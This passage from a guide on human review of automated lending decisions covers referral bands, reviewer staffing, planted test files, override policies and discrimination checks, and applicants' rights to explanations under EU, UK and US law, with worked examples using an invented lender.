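| The middle band | 15,000 | 3,000 | 2.0 |
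| A random 2% of automatic refusals | 600 | 120 | 0.08 |

Having a person review every application treats all applicants alike and, if the reviews are real, takes the decisions outside the rules on solely automated decisions. But it is expensive, and it makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive. Most files would be clear approvals or refusals, and a reviewer who has agreed with the score 50 times in a row is poorly prepared to notice that it is wrong on the 51st file.

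Reviewing the middle band of scores puts reviewers where a modest correction can change the decision, but it misses errors that move a score a long way. For example, the first section described an applicant whose card limit never reached the bureau. If that error lowers the score well below 600, no reviewer sees the file.

A random sample reaches some of those people, though only a few. It can't replace individual review under the ICO's draft, but it can measure what the other designs miss. Our earlier estimate of wrong refusals at the invented lender ran from 180 to 6,000 a year or more. Suppose reviewers check 600 randomly chosen refusals and find a factual error that changed the decision in 30 of them, or 5%. Allowing for chance, the rate among all 30,000 refusals probably lies between about 3.3% and 6.7%, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people. This estimate leaves out refusals that looked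 sound but went to people who would have repaid.

That is well worth 120 hours of work. Reviewing the middle band plus a sample of the automatic refusals looks like the best combination for most lenders. They should review the sample before sending the refusals, so that the applicants in it benefit too.

### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

When a lender sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, those applicants wait longer, and their answer depends on which reviewer picks up the file. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis built around a hypothetical credit model, that these burdens fall unevenly. Groups that lenders have historically turned away or rarely served tend to have thinner credit files, so models make less certain predictions about them and more of them end up in manual review. Two people who are equally likely to repay can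 go through different processes because the model had less data on people like one of them.

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think a referral rule could fail that test if the lender had less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model for the groups it predicts badly. They consider a rule that withholds uncertain scores and leaves the reviewer to decide without them, but any manual review brings longer waits and variation between reviewers.

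A referral is a burden for an applicant who would otherwise have been approved instantly, but it gives one who would have been refused instantly a chance to explain. The lender can check which case is more common by comparing, group by group, how many applicants are referred and how many of those get a loan.

It also matters how the lender defines "uncertain". Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the estimated chance of default, the entropy is

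H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when the model is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. This suits a system that switches from yes to no at 50%, as theirs does. Lenders refuse people at much lower risks than that. For a lender with its cut-off at a 20% chance of default, the entropy at the cut-off is only 0.72. A rule that referred everyone above 0.9 would pick out applicants with a default risk between about 32% and 68%, all of them well past the cut-off, and nobody near it. A credit lender should define its band by distance from the cut-off instead.

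Reviewers' time is better spent on applicants with short credit records than on those with long records and the same score. Two people can both have an estimated risk of 20%, one after fifteen years of detailed records and the other after eight months with a single card. For the first, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the future, which a reviewer can't predict any better than the model can. For the second, part of the uncertainty comes from missing information, which a reviewer can ask for.

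### When the reviewer should see the score

In the design that Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention, the reviewer doesn't see uncertain scores. This keeps those scores from anchoring the reviewer's judgment, but it also withholds information and assumes that people judge difficult cases better unaided. Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction, in which the reviewer sees every score and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Every applicant then goes through the same process.

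They present friction as legally safer and leave open whether it leads to better decisions. They worry most about an applicant whom the model rates a good risk but flags, and whom the reviewer then refuses. The reviewer may know something relevant, or may be acting on prejudice and using the flag as an excuse. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most overrides do no good, as if it covered lenders, but that study was about American judges deciding bail, so it is only suggestive here.

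Warnings to reviewers have a poor record. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a commercial reoffending score at sentencing if it came with written warnings about its limits. Critics objected that judges had little ability to evaluate such a tool and that a warning doesn't remove the score's anchoring effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination made no visible difference. Explaining the score may not help either. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct.

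The remaining option is to delay showing the score. The reviewer reads the file, records whether the data are right and whether anything important is missing, and enters a provisional answer before the screen shows the score. The reviewer can then change the answer but has to say why. This creates a record of the reviewer's judgment before and after seeing the score. If provisional refusals regularly turn into approvals after a high score appears, and never because of anything in the file, the score is anchoring the reviewers.

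Delaying the score adds time, perhaps a minute a file. It also hides the score only partly, because a reviewer who gets a referral knows that the score is probably in the middle band. The more serious objection is that the score may predict repayment better than the reviewer does, as both models did for most participants in the experiment. That is a good reason to show the reviewer the score eventually, and to divide the work so that the reviewer establishes the facts and the model is rerun on the corrected data. A reviewer who finds that a card limit is missing then doesn't have to guess how many points it is worth.

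### How many reviewers the lender needs

The number of reviewers needed is the annual hours of casework divided by the hours one reviewer spends on cases each year. The hours of casework are the number of cases of each type multiplied by the minutes each one takes, summed across types and divided by 60.

For the invented lender, 15,000 referrals at 12 minutes each take 3,000 hours. Challenges take 40 minutes each because the reviewer has to consider what the applicant says as well as the file, so 900 of them take 600 hours. The total is 3,600 hours, or 2.4 reviewers at 1,500 hours a year.

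The lender can't hire 0.4 of a trained reviewer at short notice, so it must choose between two and three. With two, it has 3,000 hours. If challenges keep their 40 minutes, 2,400 hours remain for the referrals, or 9.6 minutes each. Each referral would get a fifth less time, even though no one at the lender had decided to make the reviews less careful. This is how a real review becomes a formality without any change to the procedure manual. The lender should first set the minutes per review by timing careful reviewers on ordinary files, then calculate the headcount from that.

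The formula also gives an average, and applications arrive in bursts. The heaviest demand on reviewers would come if the lender used the stop button to switch the model off. At 250 working days a year, the lender receives about 400 applications a day. Reviewing them all by hand would take 80 hours, and three reviewers working six hours a day can supply only 18. One day without the model would therefore take more than four days to clear, even if the team did nothing else. A manager who knows this will hesitate to press the button, so the lender needs a plan in advance, such as borrowing staff or telling applicants that they will have to wait.

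### Planted test cases

Review hours and override rates can't show whether reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who agrees with the score on 95% of files may be checking a good model carefully or not checking at all. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the AI Act's oversight rule, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A lender can get fairly close to an experiment at low cost by planting test cases among the files reviewers see. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether screeners notice.

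To test its reviewers, the lender takes old applications, changes the identifying details, inserts a known error and puts the files into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the programme exists but not which files belong to it. Each error should have a definite correction, such as a missing card limit, a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with a similar name, or an income with an extra zero. The test can't ask whether the applicant would have repaid, because nobody knows the answer.

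Suppose the invented lender plants 150 test files a year. Fifty contain an error that makes the applicant look worse than they are, 50 contain one that makes the applicant look better, and 50 contain no error. The clean files are needed because a reviewer who distrusted everything would catch every error and still be useless. If the reviewers find 30 of the 50 errors that hurt the applicant and wrongly "correct" five of the clean files, they are clearly doing more than signing, but they miss 40% of the harmful errors. With only 50 files, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%, so the lender can use the result to guide training for the team but not to rank three individuals fairly.

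If reviewers catch a much larger share of the errors that favor applicants than of the errors that harm them, they are protecting the lender rather than the applicant. Lenders should expect this pattern, because a bad loan is eventually traced to the person who approved it, while a wrongful refusal is almost never traced to the person who made it.

The same method can measure anchoring. Two reviewers get files that are identical except for the score, which is 615 in one and 685 in the other. Any consistent difference in their answers comes from the score, though it takes dozens of pairs to establish one.

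The system must not send letters or run bureau searches for planted files, and analysts must remove them from the lender's statistics. The files must look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and be careful only with those. The 150 files add 30 hours of work. Together with the sample of refusals and an extra minute per referral for the delayed score, they raise the total from 3,600 to 4,000 hours, which three reviewers can manage.

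### The case against relying on review

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes the core of his argument. Such rules assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions". The rules then "legitimize" the use of faulty tools without fixing them, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge, who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposes institutional oversight instead, under which the organisation must justify using the algorithm at all and show that its proposed form of human review works.

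UK law now gives lenders a reason to behave as Green fears. Sargeant and colleagues point out that adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, which removes the applicant's right to contest it under those rules. If the reviewer just clicks through without examining the case, the applicant loses that right without getting a real review. The lender would be breaking the law, because such a review isn't meaningful, but the applicant has no way to know that.

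Kandikatla and Radeljić reply that the form of oversight should depend on the risk, with people deciding individual cases when the stakes are high and monitoring from a distance when they are low. That is sensible, but it addresses how much review to have, not whether reviewers notice problems. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, gives a more convincing reply by connecting oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to the correction of bias. A refused applicant may reasonably want a person to hear them and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. This is a strong argument for a human at the challenge stage, but a much weaker one for a reviewer whom the applicant never meets.

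Some cases also need someone to ask a question. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Green's evidence is mostly about people second-guessing a prediction with the same information the algorithm had, which is a different task from reviewing a case after obtaining new information, such as two payslips.

Green is right about who should carry the burden of proof. A lender that wants to count human review as a safeguard should be able to show its reviewers' catch rate on planted files. If properly trained reviewers with enough time still miss most errors of some type, the lender should instead have software check for those errors before the model runs. If it can't find a check that works, it shouldn't automate refusals that such errors could cause.

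## Handling referrals and overrides

At the invented lender, a score between 600 and 699 sends an application to a reviewer. A lender also needs triggers that don't depend on the score, because someone can score 720 on a file that mixes up two people with the same name. Payslips that don't match the form or a nearly empty bureau file should trigger a referral. US law adds another trigger, the fraud alert that a consumer who fears identity theft can put on their bureau file. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a lender can't refuse credit because of the alert and has to verify the applicant's identity instead.

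Reviewers' decisions show whether the middle band is in the right place. If they approve nearly everyone who scores 690 to 699, the lender can approve those applicants automatically. If they approve a third of the people who score 600 to 609, the band probably starts too high, and the system is automatically refusing some good applicants who score 595.

Some referrals end with a reviewer correcting the applicant's data. Suppose the reviewer adds a missing card limit and reruns the model, and the score rises from 640 to 710. Approving the applicant is then not an override, because it follows the new score. The lender should count corrections separately from overrides, which reflect disagreement with the model or the rules rather than bad data.

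### Measuring overrides

A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. A high-side override refuses one who scored above it. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the bulletin whose examiners found models in use on the wrong products, recommends these formulas:

Low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants who scored below the cut-off

High-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants who scored above the cut-off

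Suppose the invented lender lets its sales staff ask a manager to reopen an automatic refusal, and managers approve 600 applicants this way in a year. For simplicity, assume that all 30,000 automatic refusals were for scores below 600. In practice, some would be for failing a rule, such as the one on bankruptcy. Employees also stop 550 of the 55,000 automatic approvals because a final check finds a new debt.

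The 15,000 referrals are harder to classify. Some banks leave the middle band out of their override figures, since the system has no answer there for a person to depart from. The OCC called that practice inappropriate and told banks to measure from the top of the band. If reviewers approve half of the referrals, the choice makes a large difference:

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-side, counting from 600 | 600 ÷ 30,000 | 2% |
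| Low-side, counting from 700 | (600 + 7,500) ÷ 45,000 | 18% |
| High-side, counting from 700 | 550 ÷ 55,000 | 1% |

The OCC had a good reason for its view, because a lender that left out the middle band could lower its override rate by widening the band, even though its staff would then be using more discretion. But 18% is a misleading measure of rule-breaking, because the lender wants reviewers to use their judgment on referrals. It makes sense to report both figures, using 2% to control exceptions and 18% to see how much of the lending depends on human judgment.

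The OCC never set a maximum override rate. BankersOnline, a trade site, once reported a rumour that examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but warned that the written procedures contained no such figure.

### What remains of the 1997 guidance

The OCC issued its bulletin after examiners found banks using scoring models inconsistently, with "excessive overrides". It told banks to set their own maximum override rates and to sort overrides into three types. Policy overrides follow a special rule for certain applications, informational overrides rest on facts the model didn't have, such as large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC also told banks to track how each type performed and phase out any they couldn't show to be effective. It accepted that overrides might rise for a while when a bank moved from human judgment to an automated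 system.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC rescinded the bulletin. Its replacement, which the OCC announced jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in *Model Risk Management* (2026), contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the new text drops the detailed discussion of override analysis.

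Some of the old advice remains in manuals for examiners of credit card lending. The FDIC's manual has the same two formulas. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021) tells examiners that banks generally set limits on overrides in both directions. It was still on the regulator's website in July 2026, although its footnotes refer readers to the withdrawn bulletin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't depend on any of these documents, so a bank that stops tracking overrides is still liable if its staff make discriminatory exceptions. The 1997 method takes little work, and the agencies haven't published a better one.

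### When discretion helps

A loan officer may know something useful that isn't in the data, such as why a good customer missed a payment. Economists call this soft information. There may also be an agency problem, where the officer gains from approving a bad loan, for instance through a sales bonus. Field studies suggest that the value of the officer's discretion depends largely on which of these has the greater effect.

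Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them used Credit2B, whose neural network produced a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the companies an on-screen slider to raise or lower the credit line. It instructed them to use the slider to reflect private information about the customer. Neither group knew about the experiment.

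The companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit lines by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more overall. Late payment by their customers then fell by 13% more than in the control group. The whole gain came from private firms without social media accounts, about which public information was scarcest, and extra discretion made no detectable difference for other borrowers. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider got more orders but worse payment, so they seem to have accepted extra risk to win business.

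Companies in both halves of the experiment could depart from the recommendations, and did so by 62% on average, so it didn't compare people with a model working alone. Costello and her colleagues followed the loans only until February 2019, and their main measure of default was a bill that went up to 30 days overdue. A supplier also deals with its customers month after month, whereas a reviewer of personal loans may have only the application and a phone call.

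Discretion did worse in car lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024) compared human underwriting with an algorithm in a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders. The experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. Underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was wider at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

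The car-loan results suggest that difficulty alone is a poor reason to refer a case, though referral queues usually give the easy cases to the model and the difficult ones to people. A better reason is that a person can find out something the model doesn't know. The suppliers in Costello's experiment often could, and so can a reviewer who asks for two payslips, but one who only rereads the bureau file probably can't.

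Newer work mostly supports this. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan records from a fintech company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, and less when agency problems were present. A 2026 conference *Discussion* of the paper lists the kinds of soft information in the officers' written comments, including business prospects, family support and explanations of lawsuits. The study wasn't randomised, so officers may have written more comments about businesses that were better prospects anyway.

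How officers use the model also affects the quality of their decisions. In a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators decided best when they had both a large amount of information and an explanation of the model's output. That combination also reduced gender bias. In another field experiment, reported in Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an algorithm's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). These results are more hopeful than the laboratory evidence on reviewers, perhaps because the officers were doing their own jobs with real files.

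### Writing an override policy

An override policy should let staff act on soft information but not do favours. Staff can get around a ban on overrides by changing the inputs. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Berg and others on loan officers' incentives to manipulate the data to get applications approved. A lender therefore has to log every change to an income or employment field, whether or not it allows overrides.

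The policy should start by listing the permitted grounds for an override. An acceptable ground is a fact that bears on repayment and that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month. A long credit history isn't acceptable because the score already includes it, so the reviewer would be counting it twice. "Good customer" is too vague to check. The policy should name the evidence required for each ground, so that reviewers don't ask one applicant for a contract and accept a phone call from another.

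Limiting the size of override loans reduces the loss from mistakes. The invented lender might allow overrides only for loans up to 5,000, and offer that sum to someone who asked for 8,000. It also needs a limit on the number of overrides, say 2% of applicants who score below 600. If overrides reach that limit before the year ends, managers should investigate but keep allowing them. Otherwise an applicant in December could be refused only because others applied earlier.

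A second person should sign every override outside the middle band, whether it approves or refuses the applicant, so that refusing is never the easier choice. Refusing a high-scoring applicant (a high-side override) needs this check at least as much as approving a low-scoring one, because a wrong refusal never shows up in the arrears figures.

The employee should then choose a reason from a fixed list and describe the evidence in a sentence or two. The OCC's card-lending booklet suggests tracking overrides by reason, sales channel, employee and score band. The FDIC notes that banks often keep the exception label on a loan even after the condition that caused it has gone. If staff could remove the label once a borrower had paid on time for six months, the loans still labeled would make exceptions as a whole look worse than they were.

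After 12 months the lender can see how the low-side overrides performed. The OCC booklet recommends comparing them with loans in the lowest score band above the cut-off. Suppose 17% of the invented lender's loans scoring 600 to 619 fell into serious arrears, compared with 132 of its 600 overrides (22%). Suppose also that 400 of the overrides were informational and 64 of those (16%) went bad, a slightly lower rate than in the comparison group, while 68 of the 200 intuitive overrides (34%) went bad. The lender should then keep the informational overrides and end the intuitive ones, rather than tighten the policy generally.

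The lender shouldn't read much into results from very small groups. In a sample table in the OCC booklet, a bank approves two applicants with scores under 600 and both loans go bad. The failure rate is 100%, but two loans are almost no evidence of how other applicants in that range would perform.

A very low number of overrides can also be a problem. The FDIC tells examiners to look carefully at banks with no exceptions, because the lending policy may be so general that almost any decision complies with it.

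### How overrides distort the data

Overrides change the repayment record that analysts later use to judge the model. Suppose 30,000 applicants score below 600, and 35% of them would fall into serious arrears if the lender approved them all. Managers approve 600 of these applicants, and 22% of that group fall into serious arrears. An analyst who sees only those 600 loans will conclude that low scorers are much safer than they are and that the lender should lower the cut-off. A new model trained on the same loans would have the same error.

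High-side overrides can make the model look better than it is. If employees turn down 550 applicants who scored above 700 but had just taken on new debts, many of the model's worst errors never become loans, which helps keep the arrears rate among high scorers low. If the lender later removes this final check to save money, arrears will rise although the model hasn't changed.

The FDIC warns that overrides can seriously compromise validation, and that a high volume of them is equivalent to having no cut-off. Analysts can limit the damage from low-side overrides by labelling each one and calculating arrears for each score band with and without them. High-side overrides leave no repayment record, so the analyst can only report how many people are missing from each band and why.

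Overrides can also improve the model. If managers keep approving people because of a signed job contract, the application form should ask everyone about new jobs, and the lender can test whether the answer predicts repayment. If it does, the model can use it for all 100,000 applicants, including those who would not have thought to mention a new job.

### Unequal exceptions

Two applicants with the same score and the same data get the same answer when a lender relies only on scores, but they can get different answers once employees can make exceptions. This can happen even if no employee intends harm. Salespeople may find it easier to argue for applicants who talk like them, or may tell one applicant which document would help and not tell the next. The OCC's 1997 bulletin identified both overrides and unequal help as ways that disparate treatment, meaning worse treatment of a person because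 of a characteristic such as race or sex, can enter a scoring system.

This risk remains despite the end of disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that CFPB supervision now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A gap in override rates may therefore attract less attention from the CFPB than before, but treating one applicant worse than another because of sex or race is still illegal. Emails and notes in which staff explain their exceptions are an obvious place to look for direct evidence.

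The invented lender's overall override rate of 2% could hide such a problem. Suppose the 30,000 people who scored below 600 fall into two groups of 15,000, A and B, and managers approved 450 people in group A (3%) and 150 in group B (1%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points between groups this large. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't yet show unequal treatment.

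The lender should first compare the two groups' scores. Suppose all the overrides went to people who scored between 580 and 599, with 450 among 6,000 people in group A and 150 among 2,000 in group B. The override rate in that range is then 7.5% for both groups. The lender still has to find out why the model scores group B lower, which it can't learn from the override policy.

If the gap remains among people with similar scores, the lender should compare how many override requests staff made for each group. Suppose sales staff made 900 requests for group A and 300 for group B, and managers granted half of each. An audit of the managers' decisions alone would find no difference between the groups, because the difference arose earlier, when staff chose which refusals to take to a manager. If staff instead made 900 requests for each group and the gap remained, the lender should examine the managers'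 decisions.

The next step is to review the files. The 1997 bulletin described how examiners would do this, and the method still works. Examiners compare people approved through an override with people from the other group who had similar scores but were refused, and ask whether those refused were equally qualified. They also run the comparison on high-side overrides. Breaking the results down by employee and sales channel shows whether the gap comes from a few employees or from the process as a whole.

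US lenders generally can't ask applicants for a personal loan about their race or sex, so analysts often estimate these from names and addresses. These estimates are often wrong for individuals, which tends to make a real gap between groups look smaller.

If the files show that people in group B had the same evidence and nobody asked a manager to consider it, the lender should reopen those refusals. It should also ask every applicant just below the cut-off for the evidence the policy accepts, instead of relying on sales staff to start the process.

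## Giving the applicant reasons

Applicants need to know what counted against them to offer useful evidence. Most lenders explain decisions with reason codes, which are standard phrases tied to a model's inputs or to a lending rule, such as "too many recent late payments". Good codes are hard to produce because legal requirements vary by jurisdiction and a model with hundreds of inputs produces a score without a list of reasons.

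### The €10 phone contract

The fullest account of what EU law requires comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C‑203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments.

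CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had not told her enough. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council decided that the company had met its obligation, even though it had told her nothing new since.

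CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company owed her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the company should supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK received showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

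The Vienna court asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires when it lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It tied this to the right to contest, because people can't argue properly against a decision whose reasons they don't understand. If the company had produced two different results for CK, it had to explain the difference.

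The judges ruled that a lender can't comply by just handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender has to give an explanation even if the system is complex, and the applicant has to be able to understand which of their data the system used. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the data would have led to a different result.

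A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company can therefore no longer refuse access just by saying, as SCHUFA told OQ, that the factors and weights are secret.

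In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer doubt that the ruling helps consumers. Consumers can't read a formula, but experts acting for them could, and could then explain it in plain terms or use it in court. Langenbucher and Bauer read the judgment as ruling this out. That reading may be too strict, since the judges held that a formula isn't a sufficient explanation, not that nobody may see it. But CK's expert wanted her to have the means to check the calculation herself, and the judgment doesn't guarantee that.

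### What each law requires the lender to explain

Applicants have to ask for the information Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to. A lender that automates decisions also has to explain the logic in general terms when it collects the data, under Articles 13 and 14. So applicants should learn the main criteria when they fill in the form, and if they are refused, they can find out which ones decided their case.

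Article 18(8)(a) of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers the right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment of their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also use this right after a reviewer refuses them. The right took effect in Ireland on 20 November through new regulations, summarised in Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026).

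The word "risks" is unusual, and lenders will have to work out what to say about it. They could truthfully say that the bureau's data can be incomplete and that the score describes how a group of similar borrowers behaved. The directive also requires lenders to look at income and expenses, and under Article 18(11) the assessment can't rest exclusively on credit history. An applicant whose explanation lists only items from the bureau file may therefore ask what else the lender considered.

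Article 86 of the AI Act, which in practice probably won't apply until December 2027, requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to that explanation. According to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025), a law firm's analysis, it will still matter for decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because they aren't solely automated. The plumber borrowing for a work van is a likely example. If a reviewer makes a real decision on the plumber's referral, Article 86 should entitle the plumber to an explanation that neither the GDPR's rules on automated decisions nor the Consumer Credit Directive will provide.

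In the UK, Article 22C requires lenders to inform applicants about the decision, and applicants have a right of access similar to the EU's. British courts can take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

American lenders have to give less information. Regulation B entitles the applicant to the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The lender can include them in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, and it must answer a request within 30 days. According to FinRegLab, the reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Nor can it say only that the applicant fell short of internal standards or scored too low. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor mattered,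 and the guidance discourages giving more than four or five reasons.

Regulation B includes a list of sample reasons, such as "length of residence". A lender can't pick the closest one if it wasn't an actual reason for the refusal. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the key factors that lowered any credit score it used.

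These rules apply to the whole decision, so the reason doesn't always come from the model. If the invented lender refuses someone because of a recent bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the reason, whatever the score. If a reviewer refuses a referred application because the payslips don't match the form, the notice should give that mismatch as the reason. Software that lists the model's top four factors on every refusal will give the wrong reasons in both cases.

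### Fines for unexplained refusals

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company didn't give them the information the law requires.

According to the regulator's annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the answers were so general that the customers couldn't follow the decisions. The company should have explained its criteria when it collected the data and, on request, told each customer which factors were decisive in their case.

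The company accepted the fine, which the regulator had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. The company and the regulator drafted new wording that applicants can understand and that protects the company's legitimate secrets, which is fairly good evidence that a lender can do both.

Berlin's regulator had fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023, also over an automated credit card refusal. The bank had refused to give a customer understandable reasons, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. Both fines were for failing to explain a decision, so a lender could incur one even if its model was right about every applicant.

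In Austria, an energy supplier's website confirmed a customer's application and rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. As datenschutz notizen reports, the regulator accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for saying too little about the logic. It found that the bureau had also broken its transparency duties, and barred the bureau from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. A lender that buys scores therefore can't rely on the bureau to explain its decisions.

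### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Every reason implies a comparison. "Your credit history is too short" means it is shorter than someone else's, and comparing the applicant with a different person can change which reason comes first.

Suppose for the moment that the invented lender uses a simple scorecard with three inputs. The applicant who wanted 8,000 for a kitchen scored 585, against a cut-off of 600. The table gives the number of points by which this applicant falls short on each input, using three different comparisons:

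| Input | Applicants just above the cut-off | All applicants | The maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card use | 5 | 35 | 60 |
| Late payments | 15 | 25 | 85 |
| Length of credit history | 4 | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 24 | 80 | 265 |

The main reason is late payments in the first column, card use in the second and a short history in the third. All three are arithmetically correct.

FinRegLab explains that US guidance describes the first two methods and allows others that give similar results. Some lenders use the maximum score because it needs no adjustment when the cut-off moves, but this method favours whichever input has the widest range of points. Here almost anyone without a very long credit history would be told that their history is too short, including people the lender approves. Comparing applicants with people who got the loan answers their actual question, and FinRegLab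 reports that many lenders do so for this reason.

Lenders can also end up with a comparison they never chose, because many common software tools compare each applicant by default with a random sample from the data used to build the model. A lender that wants a different comparison group has to change that setting. It should choose the group before looking at the resulting reasons, since otherwise it could try several groups and pick the one whose reasons attract the fewest complaints.

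### Working out each input's contribution

In a scorecard, each input's contribution to the score is the points it receives. A model made of decision trees is harder to explain because the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, the effect of a late payment can depend on how heavily the person uses the card.

Early on, some lenders built a second, simpler model to imitate the complicated one, then explained the simpler one. FinRegLab says lenders shouldn't use this method for adverse action notices because it can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the real model. Many lenders now use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a game's winnings fairly among cooperating players.

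Suppose the invented lender has a model of this kind and refuses anyone whose estimated chance of serious arrears is above 20%. A typical approved applicant has a 6% risk, and the kitchen applicant has 22%. They differ in three ways: the applicant has high card use, a late payment and a short credit history. To share out the 16-point gap, the lender starts with the typical applicant and swaps in the real applicant's data piece by piece:

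| Data swapped in | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| High card use | 10% |
| Late payment | 8% |
| High card use and late payment | 18% |
| All three | 22% |

High card use adds 4 points if it goes in before the late payment and 10 if it goes in after (from 8% to 18%), for an average of 7. The late payment adds 2 points if it goes in first and 8 if it goes in second, for an average of 5. The short history adds 4 in any order, because in this model it doesn't interact with the others. The three contributions, 7, 5 and 4, add up to 16.

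The general rule is the same:

contribution of an input = the average, over every possible order, of (risk just after adding the input − risk just before)

Three inputs can go in six orders, but 30 can go in more than 10³². Software therefore uses shortcuts, and the right shortcut depends on the model. According to FinRegLab, lenders often use one method for decision trees and another for neural networks. Its research with Stanford economists found that only some tools reliably identify the inputs that mattered for an individual. Even good tools disagree a little, because their results depend on the comparison group and the sample size.

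### Grouping and ranking the reasons

Machine learning models often contain many versions of the same fact. FinRegLab's example is a refused applicant with eight inputs that raised the risk:

| Input | Shapley value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent late payments on cards |
| Late payments on store cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Recent late payments on cards |
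| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent late payments on cards |
| Late payments on store cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent late payments on cards |
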